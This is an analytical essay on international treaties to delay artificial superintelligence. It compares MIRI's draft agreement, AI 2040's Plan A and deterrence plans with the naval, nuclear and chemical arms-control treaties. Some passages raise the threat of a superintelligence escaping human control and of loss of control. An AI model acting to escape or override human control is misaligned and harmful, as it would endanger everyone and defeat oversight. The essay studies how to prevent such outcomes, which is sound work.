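*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, borrows more from the chemical model than any other AI draft. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and takes parts of its dispute and inspection procedures from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The team describes many of its numbers as best guesses and accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

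Article I of the draft bars every party from developing or deploying superintelligence, and from permitting work that "materially advances" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition doesn't depend on the builder's intent, so it avoids the main weakness of copying the chemical treaty's purpose test. Because nobody could safely check whether a system meets the definition, the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

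Article IV sets those limits. A party may permit training runs of less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would reach that number in about a week. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the code and data through their government, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site inspectors. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, with possible exemptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times that much compute to train.

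Existing models would stay legal, even the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025, but their owners could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. The draft also counts operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total, so developers could not avoid the cap by using low-precision arithmetic, which Miotti and Wasil's wording would allow.

Articles V to VII cover chips. Within 120 days, each party must find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and either move it to a declared site or start monitoring it where it is. Each party must also give the treaty's technical body a register of these chips and update it every 90 days. Owners keep their chips and can continue running existing models, but chips must be switched off if inspectors cannot tell what they are doing. New chips are monitored from the factory onwards. The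 deadline is very ambitious, considering that the chemical treaty's members took 26 years to destroy weapons whose locations their owners already knew. Scher and colleagues expect the smallest clusters to take until the second year to register.

Articles VIII and IX require every party to prohibit or monitor research on more efficient training methods, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal. To check compliance, the draft provides for interviews with researchers and for resident auditors in the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them. Article X adds protection and asylum for whistleblowers, and inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice. No country would have to accept more than 20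 such inspections a year. Because this limit is the same for all, inspections would cover a small country such as Luxembourg more thoroughly than a large one such as China.

If there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII allows any party to take "protective actions" to stop them. These can include cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres, but they must be proportionate and a last resort. The other parties agree not to retaliate. Although every party has this right, few countries could carry out such a strike, and none could bomb an American or Chinese data centre without risking a nuclear war.

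The larger inequality is in who runs the treaty. Article III creates an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, and the Council acts only when both agree. It can admit other states, but no state has a right to join. The table compares the Council's powers with the arrangements for chemical weapons.

| Decision | MIRI's draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
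| Inspecting a suspected site | The United States and China must both agree | The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council object within 12 hours |
| Penalising a violator | Both must agree | Two thirds of the parties voting can suspend a member's rights |
| Amending the treaty | Both must agree, and no other state can stop them | Any party can block an amendment by voting against it |
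| Paying the running costs | The United States and China pay | All parties pay, and richer ones pay more |

If a Brazilian company wanted to train a translation model with 10²³ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in person. An American company would need the same two approvals. Brazil would have no say in either case, and it would be bound by any amendment that the United States and China agreed on.

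Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects who matters in AI and that a treaty is quicker to adjust when few states have to agree. The speed is a real advantage. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a FLOP threshold immediately, and the change would last 30 days unless both powers extended it. By comparison, listing the Novichoks under the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a year and a half.

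The veto over inspections is harder to defend. The council acts only by consensus, and the draft does not require an accused member to step aside, so the United States could block an inspection of a suspected American site and China could block one of a suspected Chinese site. The other country would then have to rely on its own spies, who would at least receive all the information that the technical body collects. The draft sets the same limits on training, chips and research for every party, but these would be hardest to enforce against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

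Article VII creates a smaller inequality by allowing lighter physical inspection of militarily sensitive sites. Countries with large armed forces and intelligence agencies would benefit most. Scher and colleagues concede that this could damage the agreement if other parties saw it as unfair.

### Plan A: a shared pause with a way out

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offered a different plan in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence for good but can slow it down until the world is ready.

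Under the plan described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models. Inspectors would probably enforce the halt by checking that chips only run existing models. The United States and China then negotiate at length over how to resume training. Meanwhile, they move their chips to "white sites" that the other side can audit, and auditors in the chip factories ensure that new chips go there too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a member of the Plan A team, says that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in these sites, and that China could be just as confident about America's.

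The pause applies equally to both countries, but it doesn't immediately give them the same capabilities. If all training stopped today, the United States would keep its lead of several months. The two countries' capabilities would converge later. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan gives China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier.

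Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes an arrangement of data centres meant to ensure that neither side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the deal. The aim is to make both sides equally secure, which need not require equal numbers of chips. A state with fewer chips might accept the difference if it were sure it would notice a violation in time to respond.

The same percentage of unaudited chips can mean very different numbers of chips in two countries. Suppose the 1,000 units held by the invented leader and the 200 held by the follower each represent 10,000 H100 chips. If auditors missed 1.5% of each country's chips, the leader could be hiding 150,000 chips and the follower 30,000. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, even 30,000 chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, roughly 45 times what it took to train GPT-4. Auditing 98.5% of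 the chips would make cheating much harder but would not rule out a serious secret project in either country.

Plan A and the MIRI draft both try to slow the improvement of algorithms, but the MIRI draft would forbid people to publish or share prohibited research, while Plan A would make permitted research fully public. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that somebody could then discover and publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Openness would also help the follower more than the leader, since the leader has more secrets to lose.

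The plan gives less detail about who makes decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post, calls the plan half a deal because it explains in detail how each government would see the other's chips but contains no procedure for deciding what to do next. MIRI's draft has a procedure, under which the United States and China decide everything together. Under either plan, if the two countries disagree, training stays paused for as long as both comply.

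Both sides might not have to start at the same time, either. In a July 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised, Kokotajlo favoured the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. The final obligations could still be equal, but the United States would bear the early burden alone.

### What an equal cap would do to the leader and the follower

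"The same cap for everyone" can mean a cap on the number of chips a country runs or on the size of its training runs, and these would affect the leading country very differently.

Under a cap of 100 units each, the leader would have to retire nine million chips and the follower one million. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, the leader's chips would be worth around $280 billion and the follower's $31 billion. Used chips are worth less than new ones, so both figures are probably too high, but the ratio would be about the same. If the treaty copied the chemical rule that each possessor covers its own costs, the leader's bill would be nine times as large. In the United States, the government might also have to compensate the companies that own the chips, because the Constitution requires payment when the state takes private property.

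A cap on training runs, like MIRI's, lets both countries keep all their chips. Without a treaty, the leader could in theory use its ten million chips for a single run and perform about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a hundred days, while the follower could perform just under 2 × 10²⁸. With the treaty, neither could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in a run, but the leader could still run five times as many copies of the models that remained legal as the follower could. The leader would therefore give up much less under this kind of cap, which may be a reason to expect Washington to prefer it.

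The follower would have more to worry about, because the leader would still have its larger stock of chips if the treaty collapsed. If both countries then rushed to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, the leader would need about 28 hours and the follower nearly six days. With the more realistic holdings of 1,000 and 50 units, the follower would need 23 days. Real training runs are slower, since no company can make ten million chips work together perfectly, but the follower would still take several times as long as the leader.

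Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving the chips in place shortens the warning time before a breakout. They accept this so that people can keep using today's AI, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of protective action to compensate. Their draft also lets the Executive Council limit how many new chips the world makes each year. A follower state worried about the leader's reserve of chips might instead ask for the surplus to be destroyed, which would bring back the higher cost.

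### The case for equality, and what the leader gives up

The main argument for equal rules is that more states will accept them as legitimate. India has refused for more than half a century to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it calls discriminatory because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons. Yet India was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it admitted to having a stockpile and destroyed it. This comparison doesn't prove that India joined because the rules were equal, since nuclear weapons matter much more to its security than chemical ones did. But an Indian government would have found it very hard to give up its chemical weapons under a treaty that let China keep some.

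Equal rules are also simpler to apply. When nobody may have a weapon, a single hidden shell is a violation, and inspectors don't need to know how many others there are. If Syria had been allowed 500 shells, finding one would not have proved a violation. Similarly, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would break MIRI's rules whichever country it was in. Negotiators would not have to agree on each country's fair share or recalculate it whenever a country built a new data centre.

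Equal obligations also avoid a formal ranking that lower-ranked states could resent. Friedman argues that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment by technical means. China might well refuse to sign it, or sign and then look for a way out. MIRI's draft avoids this problem between the two leading powers but creates a similar one for the other states. France, India and Britain have nuclear weapons and AI industries, but none would have a vote on the Executive Council at first.

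The usual objection to equal obligations is that the leading state gives up more. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Friedman thinks the features of Plan A that would attract China are the ones "most likely to make the agreement unacceptable in Washington". An American senator could reasonably ask why the country with the best models and most of the chips should accept the same limits as its rival.

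Supporters of an equal ban answer that it would spare the leading state from catastrophe too. A superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten Americans and Chinese people alike, whoever had built it. In that case, the American lead would be worth nothing, because it could only have let the United States cause the disaster a few months earlier. So the more likely a government thinks it is that the race will end in disaster, the less it would expect to lose by giving up its lead.

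This is a good answer for a government that fears loss of control most, but a much weaker one for a government that mainly fears its rival. A president might think that American companies could keep a superintelligence under control, and that Chinese companies either could not or would use it for conquest. That president would see the American lead as a source of safety, and an equal treaty as removing some of the country's protection. Good evidence about how hard superintelligence is to control might change the president's mind, but a fairer formula for sharing the burden probably would not.

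The history of chemical weapons gives this answer only limited support. The United States and Russia accepted a rule that burdened them far more than anyone else. But Congress had told the army to destroy its ageing chemical stockpile in 1985, eight years before the Convention opened for signature, and both countries kept their nuclear weapons. They were giving up weapons they had largely stopped wanting. American companies are still spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build more capable AI, so the US government would have to fear superintelligence far more than it ever feared chemical weapons to agree to stop them.

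## Different limits for different states: fixed ratios and two classes of member

If a leading state will not give up its advantage, negotiators can write that advantage into the treaty. Five naval powers did so in 1922 by fixing the sizes of their fleets in an unequal ratio. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 did so by sorting states into two classes and letting only one class keep nuclear weapons. Neither treaty set a date for the parties to become equal.

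### The naval ratio of 1922

After the First World War, the United States and Japan kept building large warships, and Britain felt obliged to keep up. In November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each country, including his own, to scrap. He also proposed a ten-year halt in building capital ships (the largest warships, mainly battleships) and a fixed ratio of 10 to 10 to 6 between the American, British and Japanese fleets, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).

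The treaty, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), kept that ratio. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Although these totals were unequal, the limits on each ship were the same for all five countries, none of which could build a battleship of more than 35,000 tons or arm one with guns of more than 16 inches.

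The delegates argued hard about the starting figures. Japan first maintained that the current strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan were in the ratio 147 to 100 to 70.5, which would have justified a larger Japanese share. Hughes listed a new Japanese battleship, the Mutsu, as unfinished and due for scrapping. Japan insisted that the ship was complete and kept it. In exchange, the Americans finished two more battleships and the British built two new ones.

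The Japanese navy had wanted 70% of American strength because it calculated that it needed that much to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had made the same calculation, so they held out for 60%. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted the lower figure over the protests of his own officers. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) quotes his view of a building race with the United States: "we are simply not up to it." President Harding had intended to push a naval build-up through Congress if Britain and Japan refused to settle. Katō therefore had to weigh 60% against the probably smaller share Japan would hold after losing a race.

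In return, he also got Article XIX, in which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. This meant the Americans could not turn Guam or the Philippines into strongholds near Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that this trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Hughes thought the United States was giving up little, since he expected Congress to refuse to pay for the bases anyway.

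The three main powers scrapped or cancelled 66 capital ships, and the limits lasted until the end of 1936. But the treaty set no total for cruisers and other smaller warships, and the navies soon began competing to build those instead.

### Why Japan left

By the early 1930s, Japan's naval leaders no longer shared Katō's view. Maurer and Maurer explain that the Great Depression had turned Americans inward, and that Japanese officers decided American wealth would matter little if Congress would not spend it on ships. On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty on the first date the text allowed, 31 December 1936. Under Article XXIII, one party's notice ended the treaty for all five.

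Japan said it was ending the treaty because of the ratio. *Naval Treaty Denounced*, a newspaper report from that week, reproduces a Foreign Office statement calling the inferior ratio "so detrimental to our national prestige" that it would cause lasting discontent. The Foreign Office wanted a common upper limit instead. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the note that accompanied the notice, Hiroshi Saito wrote that Japan had asked the other powers to join it in ending the treaty, but none had agreed. He told the press that Japan would discard half its navy if the United States and Britain accepted the same maximum.

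The United States replied the same day. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, accepted that every nation should have equal security but denied that this required equal armaments, because nations have different defensive needs. The United States had two oceans to defend, so under a common limit Japan could have concentrated its whole fleet against part of the American fleet.

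It is hard to tell how much the ratio itself contributed to the collapse. The officers who wanted to leave also wanted an empire in Asia, and they would probably have resented any limit that stopped them from building. Men who favoured restraint were in physical danger. The same newspaper report mentions rumours of a plot against Prime Minister Okada over his delay in ending the treaty. In February 1936, rebellious soldiers murdered Takahashi Korekiyo in his bed. He had welcomed the treaty as prime minister and later resisted naval spending as finance minister. Still, the ratio gave the navy a grievance that ordinary Japanese people could share, which a common limit would not have done.

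Japan did not gain naval equality by leaving the treaty system. It built the Yamato-class battleships in great secrecy, and they were the most powerful in the world when they entered service in the early 1940s. But by then the United States had ordered a fleet far larger than Japan could match, and the three-fifths ratio turned out to be better for Japan than any it could have kept in an open race.

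*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues instead that the treaty favoured the party willing to leave, because the others had reorganised their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. This argument has some merit, but the other parties had two years' notice. Maurer and Maurer report that President Roosevelt at first restrained American shipbuilding in the hope of drawing Japan back to negotiations, but the treaty did not require him to wait once it had expired.

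### Nuclear haves and have-nots

A fixed ratio limits even the most favoured party, whereas the NPT sets no limit on how many nuclear weapons its privileged members may own. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. China first tested in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff. India first tested in 1974 and cannot qualify unless the parties amend the treaty, which requires the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states.

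The cutoff date was eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no country could join the privileged class by rushing to test a bomb.

All other members promise under Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They get two promises in exchange. Article IV recognises every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to exchanging equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must conclude these negotiations as well as pursue them, but thirty years later they have not done so.

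India has never accepted this arrangement. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, gave the fullest statement of its case in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), a few months after India tested five more bombs. He asked why nuclear deterrence should work in the West but not in India. He objected most to the parties' decision in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, when its original 25-year term ended. In his view, the extension made the five arsenals legitimate forever. It also deprived the countries without weapons of their best leverage, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the five failed to disarm.

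Indian governments of different parties have kept to this position. A minister told parliament in 2000 that lasting non-proliferation had to rest on "equality and non-discrimination" (Panja, in *Regarding Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference*). The Ministry of External Affairs called the NPT "a discriminatory treaty" in *Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* (2010). More recently, India described itself as a nuclear-weapon state when explaining its votes at the United Nations (*India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee*), though it does not have that status under the NPT.

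Singh was defending tests that much of the world had condemned, and his own account includes reasons other than fairness. China had attacked India in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and Singh accused China of helping Pakistan build one. India might well have wanted nuclear weapons under any treaty that let China keep its own. But inequality can matter politically even when security matters more. The American analyst George Perkovich noted in the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* in 1998 that Indian officials had been comparing the system to apartheid since the late 1960s. He warned security experts against dismissing such arguments as irrelevant.

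### Fewer bombs than expected, but no disarmament

President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and, it is generally believed, Israel. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built a few bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

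The NPT probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Germany, Japan and South Korea, which could all have built bombs, had American protection. Other states had no pressing need for nuclear weapons or could not afford them. The treaty's main contribution may have been to assure these states that their neighbours were abstaining too, with inspectors to check.

The record on disarmament is mixed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. Most of that reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from separate agreements between Washington and Moscow, the last of which has expired. The privileged states are now modernising their arsenals, and China is also enlarging its own.

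In 2026, the NPT's 191 parties ended their review conference without agreement for the third time in a row. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft dropped a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five recognised nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. In the end, a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme prevented agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers against neglecting their own promises while assuming that other states would keep theirs.

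### Freezing each country's share of compute

None of the main AI drafts contains a ratio like that of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. Such a clause could read, "The total computing power of the parties shall not exceed 600 units, of which the leader may hold five sixths and the follower one sixth." If the leader started with 1,000 units and the follower with 200, this would leave them with 500 and 100, the same as if each had given up half.

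Their positions would still change in a way the ratio does not show. The table shows how long each would need to complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁷ FLOP if the treaty collapsed and each used all its chips at the speeds assumed earlier.

| Units held by leader and follower | Leader's time | Follower's time | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 200 (no treaty) | 28 hours | 140 hours | 112 hours |
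| 500 and 100 (5 to 1) | 56 hours | 280 hours | 224 hours |
| 100 and 20 (5 to 1) | 280 hours | 1,400 hours | 1,120 hours |
| 100 and 100 (common cap) | 280 hours | 280 hours | None |

Deeper proportional cuts would therefore lengthen the leader's head start, in this case from under five days to nearly 47. They would also give the follower longer to react, because the leader's run would take twelve days instead of one. Whether this made the follower safer would depend on what it could do in those twelve days. If it could only start its own run, it would still lose.

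A leader that doubts the inspectors would have a better reason than pride for wanting the ratio, because its larger allowance would protect it against cheating by the follower. Under a common cap of 100 units, a follower that hid another 50 would have 50% more than the leader. Under the 500 and 100 split, hiding 50 units would bring the follower to 150, less than a third of the leader's total, and it would have to hide 400 to draw level. The follower would not have this protection, although it has just as much reason to worry about hidden chips.

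Negotiators would face more complicated disputes than the one over the Mutsu. They would first have to agree on the present proportions. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute. McGuire's comparison of chip output suggests a twentyfold advantage in new production. If the total were 600 units, China's share would be 100 at a ratio of 5 to 1, about 55 at 10 to 1, and about 29 at 20 to 1. They would also have to decide who owns a chip that an American company operates in Malaysia and rents to a Chinese firm.

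R Street objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) does not track its capability. This is a good objection to a ratio of capabilities but a weaker one to a ratio of chips, because inspectors can establish how many chips there are and how fast they run. But tonnage was itself a worse measure of naval power than it seemed in 1922. By 1941, aircraft carriers could sink battleships from far beyond the range of the battleships' guns, and the battleships that the treaty had rationed became the main targets at Pearl Harbor. A chip ratio could go out of date in the same way if better algorithms made chips less important.

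A ratio of chips would also not prevent superintelligence by itself, because the leader could use its 500 units for one huge training run. The naval treaty dealt with a similar problem by adding equal limits on each ship. An AI treaty could combine unequal chip totals with the same FLOP limit on every training run. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would preserve most of the American advantage in chips without stating it in any article, and China might find that easier to sign than an explicit 5 to 1 ratio.

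### AI plans with two classes

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the most prominent plan modelled on nuclear strategy. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes treating advanced chips somewhat like uranium. Governments would record where the chips are, stop smuggling, and protect the files that contain powerful models. The aim is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, which is in the interest of both the United States and China. Both countries would continue to develop AI.

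Between the United States and China, the plan relies on deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one power made a bid for superintelligence that could let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They therefore oppose a secret American crash programme, since China would probably discover it and respond. The great powers would be restrained roughly equally without needing a treaty with each other, but they would remain unequal with all other states.

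Barnett and Scher point out that under this plan, each project would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a rival government to watch and sabotage it. They doubt that this balance would last, especially if training stopped requiring thousands of visible chips, and they rate the risk of war as high. Both work for MIRI, which favours an international halt, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would need to answer the objection regardless of who raised it.

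In July 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a club of states in a plan called "Chips for Peace". The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and preventing non-members from undercutting them, mainly by withholding chips. The United States and its allies could attempt this because they controlled most of the supply chain for advanced chips. The plan resembles the NPT's exchange of peaceful benefits for restraint, but all its members would have to regulate their own developers, whereas the NPT puts few restrictions on the five nuclear powers' weapons programmes.

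Later versions put more weight on winning. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use its control of chips to gain a decisive lead, then offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it. He too compared the offer to Atoms for Peace. In December 2025, the US government launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that cooperate on supplies of chips and minerals. It resembles the supply part of O'Keefe's plan but lacks the shared safety rules. The leverage from controlling chips has shrunk since 2024, because the United States has agreed to sell some advanced chips to China and Chinese companies have trained competitive models on domestic chips.

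Another kind of two-class treaty would let one or two projects continue under supervision while everyone else abstained. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single multinational laboratory with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues want a globally monitored project to be one of the conditions for ending the halt they propose. Finke warns that such a project could become more powerful than any of the states that created it, and that a state whose participation was required could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

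Supervision would at least reverse one feature of the NPT that other states resent. NPT inspectors mainly watch the countries that have promised not to build bombs. Inspectors under an AI treaty of this sort would spend most of their time inside the privileged projects, where the danger would be greatest. That might not satisfy France or India, but it would be easier to defend than the NPT's arrangement.

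Scher and colleagues also argue that the other countries would need some limit. They estimate that if only the United States and China halted, the next most advanced country would catch up with them in perhaps a couple of years.

### Who wants to keep the lead, and why

Many American supporters of a lasting lead think that whoever builds superintelligence first may stay ahead permanently. Amodei argued in January 2025 that AI could help build better AI, so even a temporary lead might become durable, and that democracies rather than China should hold that lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would also help with safety. The United States could spend part of a two-year lead making its systems controllable, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. In this view, an agreement that shortened the lead could make an accident more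 likely.

Others expect China to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argue that the rule of law would make American companies obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party made sure that Chinese organisations did not. They add that slowing everyone down would benefit China because China is behind. They conclude that the United States should avoid AI arms control, and do not argue for a better ratio. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows why fear of cheating is reasonable. But the same fear could lead an American government that wanted a treaty to insist on a larger allowance, as the insurance described above.

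A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI rejects the case for racing, arguing that a race would damage both countries' interests even if neither was ahead. *Contain and verify*, an essay by a former member of OpenAI's team on readiness for advanced AI, argues that building powerful AI first would not be enough for a good outcome, even if the United States did so safely. China would still have its chips and engineers, and the United States would have to prevent it from building a dangerous system, negotiate with it, or accept the risk.

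Barnett and Scher list other requirements for an American project, such as keeping its models from terrorists, avoiding war, and preventing the people in charge from seizing power at home. They also consider the risk of losing control high, and a lead does not protect against an American accident.

The main weakness of a two-class treaty is that, if nobody can control superintelligence, even two states authorised to build it could cause the catastrophe that the treaty was supposed to prevent. Restricting dangerous AI to a few states makes sense as a protection against terrorists, because fewer copies mean fewer chances of theft. To guard against loss of control, the treaty would have to prohibit superintelligence for all members, and could set unequal limits only on less dangerous systems.

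### What could take the place of a nuclear test?

The NPT separates nuclear-weapon states from other members by whether they had exploded a bomb by the end of 1966. This dividing line works because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide or fake. AI has no comparable event, since models improve gradually and companies do not always reveal what their best ones can do.

The nearest equivalent might be a record of past training. A state would belong to the first class if a developer on its territory had completed a training run above some number of FLOP before a given date. If that date were the end of 2025, public estimates suggest that the United States, China and perhaps France would qualify at a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but probably only the United States would at 10²⁶. American and Chinese negotiators could each offer technical reasons for the threshold that favored their own country.

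A capability test would track the danger more closely, but it would reward states for having built the most dangerous systems. A test based on possessing a capable model would exclude almost no state, because open-weight models are free to download. If the test were based on chips, negotiators would have to decide whether Taiwan, which manufactures many of the most advanced ones, belongs in the first class, and China would not accept Taiwan as a state.

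The drafters could discourage a last-minute race by choosing a cutoff date that had already passed, as in the NPT. A future date would give every ambitious government a reason to finish a large training run before it.

A treaty could also name the privileged states instead of using a technical criterion, as the MIRI draft does when it makes the United States and China the first members of its Executive Council. This openly acknowledges their power, but it gives other countries no way to qualify. A rule based on safety would be fairer. Any state could run a supervised project once its developers had proved to inspectors that they could control their systems and protect them from theft. At first, the United States and China might be the only countries able to meet this standard, but India could work towards it, whereas it can never meet the Non-Proliferation Treaty's requirement that a nuclear-weapon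 state have exploded a nuclear device before 1967. However, nobody yet knows how to prove that a very advanced system is under control, so inspectors applying the standard honestly might have to reject every project.

### Would both sides sign, and stay?

The best argument for an unequal treaty is that the leading state may refuse any other kind. The five nuclear powers would almost certainly have rejected an NPT that required them to disarm first, which could have left the world with no treaty and more nuclear-armed countries. An American president who sees the country's AI lead as protection might accept a 5 to 1 ratio but never a common cap. Leading states do not always keep their advantage, though. In 1921, the United States could have outbuilt Britain but settled for parity because Congress and the public wanted to save money. After SALT I let the Soviet Union have more missiles in 1972,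 Congress used the Jackson amendment to demand equality in future treaties.

A follower's willingness to stay depends largely on what it expects outside the treaty. If, without a treaty, the follower would double its 200 units every year while the leader's 1,000 grew by half, the follower would overtake the leader in the sixth year, and a permanent 5 to 1 ratio would soon become intolerable. If the growth rates were reversed, the leader would have almost twelve times as many units as the follower after three years, and 5 to 1 would look generous. Katō expected something like the second outcome in 1922, but by 1934 Japan's admirals had persuaded themselves to expect the first.

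China's position is now in between. If its chip production keeps falling further behind, as McGuire projected, it might find a frozen share attractive. Yet Chinese models are only months behind, and a government that expected to make its own advanced chips within ten years would be reluctant to give up the benefit. Maurer and Maurer expect China to refuse real limits on its nuclear weapons until it has nearly as many as the United States. If they are right, China would probably treat a compute ratio the same way.

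But China has accepted formal inequality when the inequality favoured it. It joined the NPT in 1992 as one of the five states allowed to keep their nuclear weapons. It might therefore readily agree to an AI treaty that gave China and the United States the same special rights and denied them to everyone else. India would then object, as it did to the NPT in 1968, and so would other countries with their own AI industries.

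## One common limit reached by unequal steps

It would be hard to persuade the United States to accept a common cap, or China to accept a permanent ratio. Negotiators could instead set the same final limit for everyone and let the parties reach it differently. The state furthest above the limit would cut the most, some states would have longer to comply, and some would receive money or technology in return. Two 1987 treaties worked roughly like this: the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer.

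### Zero missiles, from unequal starting points

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its text gave both countries 18 months to destroy the shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the rest (Reagan Library, 1987). The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to a history of the inspections from the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each.

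The two governments took years to agree on what "equal" meant. According to *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]*, a history by the American nonprofit NTI, the Soviet Union wanted in 1985 to have as many SS-20 warheads as the United States, Britain and France had on all their systems combined. In October 1986, at the Reykjavik summit, the two sides settled on 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. Fourteen months later they signed a treaty that set the number at zero and excluded British and French missiles. A treaty on chips could revive this argument, because China might want chips in Britain, Japan or the Gulf states to count towards the American total.

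The Soviet Union had good reasons to accept the larger cut. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the SS-20 could not reach the American mainland. The Soviet government removed that threat by giving up a thousand more missiles than the United States did. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on arms, and both countries still had thousands of longer-range nuclear weapons.

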